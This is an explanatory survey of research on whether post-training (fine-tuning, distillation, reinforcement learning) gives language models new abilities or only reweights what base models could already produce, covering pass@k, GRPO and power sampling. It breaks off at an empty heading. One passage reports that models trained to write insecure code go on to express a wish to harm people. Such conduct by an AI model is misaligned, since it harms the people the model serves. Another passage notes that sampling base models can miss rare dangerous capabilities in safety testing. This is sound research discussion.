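# Post-training capability gains that reweighting of base-model modes cannot explain

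## Base models, post-training and the selection account

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of books, web pages and computer code. The result is called a base model. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on example answers, distillation from another model and reinforcement learning. It turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes working programs and solves competition mathematics problems.

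Post-trained models score much higher on reasoning tests than their base models, and researchers disagree about why. According to the selection account, pretraining on human writing leaves a model with many ways of answering, some competent and some careless, and post-training makes the competent ones more frequent without adding abilities. Critics think post-training also builds abilities the base model lacked. The dispute is over whether what a base model can already produce limits what post-training can achieve.

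### What a base model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it predicts the next one, and repeating that step produces a whole answer, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

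p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token in a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. At 0.9 per token, that falls to roughly 10⁻²³. Almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, but much of it is so improbable that nobody will ever sample it.

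A base model continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer a question. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained descendant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, so the selection account easily explains the difference.

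Harder cases depend on how much skill prediction requires. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, point out that to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, a model needs the algorithm for long multiplication. They also explain why a base model may not show a skill it has. A base model that can write good code will often write bad code, because its training data contain both and good code is not always the likelier continuation.

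### Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write its objective as the sum of log π(y | x) over all the pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize this sum, which makes the example answers more probable. Distillation similarly trains a student model on the output of a teacher, which is usually a stronger model. The student learns either to imitate the teacher's answers or to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token.

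Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on prompts without example answers. The model samples answers, and a program gives each finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training aims to maximize the average reward over these samples.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, brings these methods under one formula. Each method updates the parameters using the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from outside the model and a coefficient that is always 1, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own text and a coefficient that can be negative. Rejection fine-tuning lies between them. The model generates answers, a filter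 discards the wrong ones, and the model then undergoes ordinary supervised training on the rest.

Whether the training text comes from a teacher or from the model itself matters a great deal for the selection account. A teacher can supply a solution that the student would not have written in a billion attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the model has already sampled.

### One GRPO update

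*DeepSeekMath* introduced the algorithm behind many of the experiments in this debate, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Take a single mathematics problem and sample a group of eight answers from the current model (*DeepSeekMath* used 64). Score each one. Suppose that two are right and six are wrong, so that the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each answer then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation:

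Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its answer, even the tokens of a bad step in a correct answer. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group average instead.

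Two mechanisms limit how far training moves the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio within one update. A second term penalises the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference copy, so the penalty grows as the model drifts away. Both mechanisms favour small departures from the starting point, although hundreds of small steps can add up to a large one.

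If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. This is the mechanical reason to think that reinforcement learning can only amplify what the base model already does. It isn't a proof, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, and training on solvable problems may change the probability of solving the others.

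### Measuring what a model can produce

Sampling one answer per problem reveals little about the range of answers a model can give. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI found that Codex, an early model for writing code, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. They measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

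If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p, however, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n contain no correct one. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

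Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The naive formula with p = 0.2 gives about 0.67.

Pass@k also depends on sampling settings. A higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, raises pass@k when k is large because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct answer. Users can't benefit directly from a high pass@k, since someone or something must still pick out the correct answer. Lucky guesses also inflate the score when answers are easy to guess. Pass@k is still the standard measure of what a base model can produce.

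### From simulators to personas

The strongest form of the selection account covers all of post-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says that what a model acquired in pretraining sets the same limit on what reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models and clever prompting can achieve. Others apply the account only to reinforcement learning.

The idea grew out of a description of base models as simulators, which some alignment researchers used from 2022 onwards. They compared a base model to a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text to the things that move under those laws. A simulator has no single level of skill. Given the first lines of a weak student's essay, it ought to produce a weak essay. On this view, a poor answer does not prove that the model can't give a better one, and no simulated character can be more capable than the model that runs it.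 The view leaves open whether further training could make the model itself more capable. It also holds that goals and temperament belong to the simulated character and can change with the prompt.

Post-training also used little compute and data at the time. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2 per cent of what pretraining used, so it was natural to suppose that post-training could teach a model only a little.

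In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned that supposition into an explicit claim about capability, the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 selected examples, and human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. This is impressive evidence about style, but the 300 test prompts were mostly the sort of thing people ask a chat assistant. Even if 1,000 examples are enough to make a good assistant, a million might teach the model more.

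In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert treats post-training as elicitation but rejects the superficial version of that view, in which post-training only changes tone. He argues that it now changes how models behave, most obviously in their long chains of thought. He also gives the main counterargument to his own theory, that the very large fine-tuning sets of earlier open models were meant to teach specific skills.

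*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis more exactly. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then examines how much shorter that program gets when it can call a pretrained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. With a base model, however, reaching the best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. This definition makes the hypothesis measurable but weakens it as a claim about limits, because 151 kilobytes of plain English is about 25,000 words, enough for a manual on a new method.

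In the persona selection model, described in Anthropic's 2026 essay, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas and post-training updates it. Each training answer raises the weight of the personas that would have given it and lowers the weight of the rest. Most of the evidence for this concerns character. For example, models that learn to write insecure code go on to express a wish to harm people, as though training had selected a malicious author. The essay explicitly allows for post-training to add new abilities, such as the syntax of Anthropic's tool calls, which no persona in the pretraining data could have known.

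Marks and colleagues separate the claim that post-training merely elicits existing abilities from the claim that it selects a character, and they call the question about abilities poorly understood. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to acquire chess skill from scratch. They expect elicitation to explain less as post-training grows. One can therefore accept that post-training selects a character and still reject the claim that it only elicits abilities.

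### The account as a mixture

The selection account becomes precise if one writes the base model as a weighted sum of modes, a mode being a recurring way of answering:

p_base(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · mᵢ(y | x)

Here mᵢ(y | x) is the probability of answer y when the model responds in mode i, and the weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1. Post-training replaces the weights and leaves the modes alone:

p_post(y | x) = Σᵢ w′ᵢ(x) · mᵢ(y | x)

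The weights depend on the prompt, so training may favor one mode for algebra and another for geometry. Marks and colleagues describe a strict view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", which in this notation also determines how the weights change. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the mode gave to the training answer, as in Bayes' rule. They find this view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

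A toy example shows the appeal of the selection account. Suppose a base model has a careful mode with weight 0.1 that solves 60 per cent of some class of problems, and a careless mode with weight 0.9 that solves 5 per cent. The model solves 10.5 per cent overall. It is then trained on two answers, each twelve times as likely under the careful mode. By Bayes' rule, the careful mode's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.57 after the first answer and 0.94 after the second, and accuracy rises to about 57 per cent. Two examples have multiplied the score by more than five without teaching the model anything, though no reweighting of these modes could raise it above 60 per cent. Whether reweighting can explain a gain depends on what counts as a mode. If every possible answer can be its own mode, any change is a reweighting.

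### Why the answer matters

If the account is right, alignment training that favours honesty and care can raise test scores, but only up to a ceiling fixed by pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* concludes from the account that anyone who wants fundamentally more capable models should spend on pretraining. If the account is wrong, using compute for reinforcement learning gives models new abilities as well as making them more reliable. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether the account holds depends on the model and the task, and recommends using mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, to teach the component skills that reinforcement learning will need.

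This question also matters for safety testing. Suppose a developer wants to know, before a long reinforcement learning run, whether the finished model could carry out a cyberattack. Under the selection account, the developer could sample the base model many times and treat its best attempts as a forecast of the worst case. But if post-training can build new abilities, finding no successful attempts in the base model rules out very little. Even under the selection account, the test might miss something because, as Qu notes, finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

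### Base models and starting models

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that started from models already put through instruction tuning or distillation, rather than from base models. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent but did not improve pass@k, a result that supporters of the selection account often cite. The run started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a fine-tuned model, not what post-training as a whole added to the base model.

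The term "base model" can hide earlier post-training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct their "base pre-trained model", although its maker had already tuned it to follow instructions. Before any reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 2,048 worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles in an invented notation, some reasoning forwards and some backwards. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to choose the better method for each puzzle, and they saw no new methods emerge. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning selected between existing methods, but supervised fine-tuning, itself a form of post-training, had just trained the model to use both.

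Lambert observes that mid-training and better data mixtures are making base models more flexible, so a recent "base" checkpoint may already contain some of what post-training used to supply. Using an already post-trained model as the baseline can mislead in either direction. A gain over an instruction-tuned model may only recover solutions that instruction tuning had made rare, while the lack of a gain over a distilled model is compatible with distillation having already added the ability.

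## Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing solutions

If reinforcement learning only reweights answers a model could already give, then the starting model should solve whatever the trained model solves, given enough attempts. The pass@k result in *DeepSeekMath* was an early hint of this, but it covered only one model and two benchmarks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison across many models and tasks, and its results are still the best-known evidence for the reweighting view.

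### Crossing curves

Yue and colleagues mostly compared models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each with a version trained with RLVR, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some post-training. The researchers sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem from each model.

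With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models easily outperformed the base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models caught up and then passed them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every k.

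The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 steps, single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. After 150 steps, the trained model's pass@256 was still within a point of the base model's, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, it was still a point ahead.

The problems solved before and after reinforcement learning overlap almost completely. On AIME24, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

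Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens at every step. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the answers the base model tends to give. This evidence is thin because it covers only two AIME24 problems with 16 answers each, and because an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Compared with ten certain tokens, ten tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 7 per cent but make the answer 10³⁰ times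 less likely.

### Whether the crossings are real

Pass@k curves are weaker evidence than they look. The scores at k = 50 and k = 51 come from the same answers, so a trained model can seem to fall behind over a long stretch of the curve by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public RLVR models at the usual token limits, requiring statistical support for both the trained model's lead at small k and its loss at large k on the same problems. Only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

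Token limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, one 1.5B starting model hit the limit on 31 per cent of its answers, against 12 per cent for the trained version, and unfinished answers usually count as wrong. Yang therefore allowed 32,000 tokens on a fresh set of 1,060 competition problems. Under that limit, two trained 1.5B models fell behind their starting model at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two 7B models showed no reliable loss. The crossing therefore occurs in some models but is not a general result of RLVR.

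Yang also traced the loss to particular problems. One starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, the trained model solved hard problems more often. The loss at large k came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

### Counting problems gained and lost

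Averages can hide which problems a model starts or stops solving after training. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) sorted every problem by whether the trained model, the starting model, both or neither solved it at least once.

| Trained model | Both | Only trained | Only starting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
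| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The budgets were large, at 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 on the other tasks, except for OLMo, which got 256. Losses exceed gains in every row. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which came from an unusually long reinforcement learning run, gained 48 problems and lost 175. It started from a distilled model, not a base model.

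Wu and colleagues also ran ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that had been part of its training data. In graph colouring, a model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On the hard version, ProRL solved 96 per cent of puzzles in one attempt, while its starting model solved 12 per cent. With 2,048 attempts each, both solved all of them. On some dice puzzles, the starting model solved none in four attempts but all of them in 8,192, while ProRL needed only 32 attempts to solve them all. A test limited to four attempts would have made it look as if training had created the ability.

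However, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on three kinds of puzzle. On graphs with 20 points, it solved everything within eight attempts, while the starting model reached only 90 per cent after 4,096. On a task of transforming rows of digits, it led by 68 to 57 per cent at 2,048 attempts. Boxnet, a task with a strict answer format, is the hardest of the three for the selection account to explain. ProRL led by 7 points on the first attempt and by 15 points after 16,384, so the gap grew with more sampling. Wu and colleagues had cleaned up the starting model's formatting before scoring, which makes it less likely that ProRL had merely learned the format. The totals in the table exclude these puzzles.

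The losses are also hard to explain on the selection account. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor and takes the added probability from the wrong answers. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall at any k, because the chance of success on each attempt rises. The account can explain the losses only if modes span many problems. Training then makes a mode more likely because it succeeds on most of those problems, and the few on which it fails become harder to solve. Yang's repeated wrong answers fit this explanation well.

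### Matching reinforcement learning without training

There is a more direct way to test the account, which is to get the trained model's accuracy out of the base model without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if reinforcement learning makes likely answers even likelier, one can do the same thing by hand. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α:

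p_α(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^α

With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Lowering the temperature also sharpens probabilities, but one token at a time, without accounting for what follows. Suppose an answer can start with token A, which leads to one full answer with probability 0.4, or token B, which leads to two with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling starts with A 61 per cent of the time, because A leads to the most likely full answer. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent starts with A only 16 per cent of the time, because B is the more likely first token.

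Summing the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible, so the method approximates. It writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule based on the base model's probabilities. It repeats this revision ten times for each block. Generating an answer takes about nine times the usual number of tokens, but the method uses no correct answers or rewards.

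On MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 for a version trained with GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3 and the GRPO version 53.7, though the GRPO version had been trained only on mathematics. However, low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0 on MATH500, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from GRPO. Power sampling's largest reported win over GRPO, on HumanEval with a Phi-3.5 model, is weak evidence because GRPO had made that model worse.

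Later work has made the method faster but not much more accurate. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by generating many candidates in parallel. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximates the power distribution far more closely, but finds gains over low-temperature sampling only where the base model already suits the task reasonably well. This is roughly what the selection account predicts, because sharpening helps when a model's most likely answers are good but cannot find good answers to which the model gives a low probability.

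### A few decisions in each answer

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a small number of uncertain decision points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for such points in Qwen3-4B-Base after training it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The training raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Power sampling recovered 18 per cent of the gain on MATH-500 but did not consistently improve results on the harder AIME problems, where it also doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition.

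A further experiment combined the base model and the trained model to generate answers. Given the same partial answer, the hybrid sampled the next token from the base model unless the two models differed on which token was most probable, in which case it used the trained model's choice. The models differed at about 4 per cent of tokens, and using the trained model's choice there raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain over the base model. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered at least 86 per cent of the gain for three different pairs of models.

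Every hybrid answer to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. This is a good example of selection, since the word has no mathematical content. The later choices added another 5.2 points but are harder to describe. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of these choices were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model pause and reflect did not reproduce the benefit, and a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Part of the benefit came from committing to a likely token, because using the base model's own top choice at the same positions, after the same opening, gave 14.7 per cent.

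It is unclear whether this counts as reweighting. The base model wrote 96 per cent of the text, so it evidently had most of the skill needed to carry out a solution. But 4 per cent of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything that follows. If a grandmaster overruled a club player on two moves in a game, the club player might well win, but that wouldn't mean he could already play like a grandmaster. The result shows that reinforcement learning changed few choices, but not how likely the base model was to make those choices at the right moments. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether reinforcement learning creates new paths of reasoning.

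### Lucky guesses

Guessing can considerably inflate pass@k scores at large k on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They credit an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. They argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer, and that ordinary pass@k misses this improvement.

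Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So the base model's successes were not all luck, although the samples are small, and one sound solution per problem doesn't show how many of the other correct answers were guesses.

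Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its answer changed, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. In 19 of 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after RLVR. A judge who rejects an answer for its poor reasoning may therefore miss a real ability that the text does not show.

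Tasks with hard-to-guess answers avoid this difficulty, but the evidence from them is mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved pass@k on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at every k from 8 to 64. Its successor, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), still had a 5-point lead there at k = 128, while its lead on the 2025 AIME problems had shrunk to 1.2 points, which the report attributes to the small range of possible AIME answers. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave the original 7B AceReason model and its starting model up to 2,048 attempts on LiveCodeBench, they scored almost the same on the newer version of the test, at 63.4 and 64.1 per cent, a result that guessing doesn't explain. In formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) likewise found that GRPO helped a great deal up to 16 attempts and progressively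 less beyond that.

### Lost diversity

Large-k scores can fall even when a model has become much better. For example, a starting model might solve each of 100 problems 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model always solves 90 of them and never solves the other ten. At k = 256, the starting model scores 99 per cent and the trained model 90. It would be odd to call the trained model less capable because it can no longer solve ten of the problems.

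Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by raising the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. Its large-k scores improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This test is weaker than it looks, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still arrive at the same answer, so matching the randomness of tokens does not restore the variety of answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL had higher average token entropy than its starting model (0.52 versus 0.44) but about half the entropy in its final answers (0.66 versus 1.30).

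Better evidence comes from methods that keep more variety. The hybrid that Zhang and colleagues built almost matched the trained model on one attempt. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, against 61.4 for the trained model and 61.6 for the base model, though its lead over the base model was not quite statistically reliable. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) changes the training so that the model explores more. On GSM8K, ordinary GRPO had fallen behind the base model by 64 attempts, but the new method still led the base model at 128, by 92.9 to 91.4 per cent. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) reports a variant that outperformed its starting model from 16 to 1,024 attempts on AIME24, a test of only 30 problems.

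These results are evidence against the losses being a general limit of reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence of new abilities. On GSM8K, the base model's score was still rising at k = 128, where its deficit was 1.5 points, down from 18 at k = 8.

### Well-covered benchmarks

Most of these experiments use competition mathematics and short programs, which are plentiful in pretraining data. ProRL argues that the crossing appears only in domains the base model had already learned well. MATH500 also leaves little room for improvement, because ProRL's starting model solved 99.6 per cent of it with 8,192 attempts, so training could have added at most two problems.

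Wu and colleagues reply to this objection with their results outside mathematics, where ProRL-1.5B-v2 still lost 113 problems and gained 39. The model gained about 6 per cent of the problems that the starting model had never solved, both outside mathematics (39 of 705) and within it (9 of 136). New problems made up a larger share of its successes outside mathematics (3.6 per cent, against 0.7 per cent within it), which seems to favour the objection, but far fewer mathematics problems were left to gain. Almost half of the 705 were factual questions from SimpleQA, and practice at reasoning will not supply a missing fact. The low number of gains is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning rarely extended what these models could do on these benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks that a model could learn through practice.

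## Very small probabilities and whether the selection account can be tested

When a trained model solves a problem that its starting model failed thousands of times, a supporter of the selection account can reply that the starting model would have solved it eventually. No amount of sampling can refute this, because it is always possible to draw more samples. The reply is also, in one sense, always correct, but a claim that fits every possible result makes no predictions. Testing the account therefore requires a limit on how improbable an answer can be and still count as something the starting model could already produce.

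### Why the loosest version cannot be false

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero. Every token therefore gets some probability at every step, and so does every finite string, as Wu and colleagues point out. Now take any trained model and give each answer the weight

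v(y | x) = p_post(y | x) / p_base(y | x)

The denominator, the base model's probability, is never zero, so the weight always exists. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these weights gives the trained model's probabilities exactly, so the result of any training is a reweighting of the base model.

This argument would also imply that pretraining adds no abilities, which nobody who holds the selection account means to claim. Before any training, a network with random parameters already gives every string a positive probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and it treats them about equally, a particular 300-token proof has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. By the same reasoning, pretraining merely reweights what the random network could already write.

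Sampling software can make some of these probabilities exactly zero. Wu and colleagues, like many others, used top-p sampling with a value of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and discards the rest. An answer that contains a discarded token will never appear, however many samples one draws, even though the model itself gives it a positive probability.

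### The optimum of regularised reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty leads to the same conclusion more formally. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on training models from human preferences, derive the solution:

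π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Physicists know the form of π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

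The best possible model is thus the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model is correct with probability c. The optimum is then correct with probability

c* = c · e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c · e^(1/β))

If c is one in a million, a β of 0.1 raises it to 2.2 per cent and a β of 0.05 raises it to 99.8 per cent. A β of 0.003 makes even a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁷ a near certainty. Under the formula, then, training with a small enough β can make any answer common, however rare it was. But the formula describes only the end point of training. Actual training learns from samples, and if one answer in a million is correct, only one in 125,000 groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

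Solving the same formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to train a model without a separate reward model. It also means that every model is the optimum for some reward, provided that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. That includes a student distilled from a much stronger teacher, and even an unrelated model from another company that uses the same tokens. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) cautions that the identity does not mean training maximized any fixed verifier's reward. Because one can always work out a suitable reward afterwards, the existence of such a reward is not evidence of selection.

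The formula does make predictions when the reward is fixed in advance. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. Wu and colleagues proved that pass@k can never fall under such a change. The relative frequencies of the correct answers also stay the same, so if the starting model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, the trained model should too. Yet success rates fall on some problems, and not only by chance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that Qwen3-14B-Base solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but in none after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A correct program from the base model sorted the numbers first, while every program from the trained model ran out of time.

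### One string or every correct answer

The probability of a single string is a poor measure of what a model can do. In an informal test, someone asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini for a short program that swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, then looked up the probability of its answer under GPT-4's base model. The average log-probability was −0.90 nats (natural-log units) per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.41 for a typical token. If the answer was 300 tokens long, its total probability was about 10⁻¹¹⁷, too low for anyone ever to have sampled it from the base model.

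That does not prove a new ability, because the base model's own answer to the same question was also very improbable. It averaged −1.87 nats per token, which at the same length gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁴⁴. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is.

The quantity that matters is the total probability of all the correct answers:

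s(x) = Σ p(y | x), over every correct answer y

Suppose there are 10¹¹⁵ correct ways to write the program, with different variable names, comments and spacing, and each has a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁷. The model will then write a correct program 1 per cent of the time. Nobody can add up so many terms, but the share of correct answers in a sample estimates the total. Wu and colleagues therefore call a problem accessible to a model if s(x) exceeds a stated threshold, not merely zero.

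Even the total probability can be tiny. If a task takes twenty correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A test with 1,024 attempts then has a 0.1 per cent chance of recording any success. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95 per cent, the model finishes 36 per cent of the time. A pass@k test would appear to show a new ability, although the base model could already take every step and training only made it more reliable.

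Critics of the pass@k evidence like this example because most of the tested problems are much shorter than this one. One response is that gains of this kind run out once every step is reliable. They do, but this limit matters little if reliable steps make possible most of what people want from a model.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that half the model's answers come from a careful mode that gets every step right, and half from a careless mode that gets every step wrong. The average accuracy per step is still 50 per cent, but the model now finishes the task half the time, about 500,000 times as often as with independent errors. Selection easily explains an improvement in this second model because it has a careful mode to select, which the first model lacks.

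### A version with fixed modes

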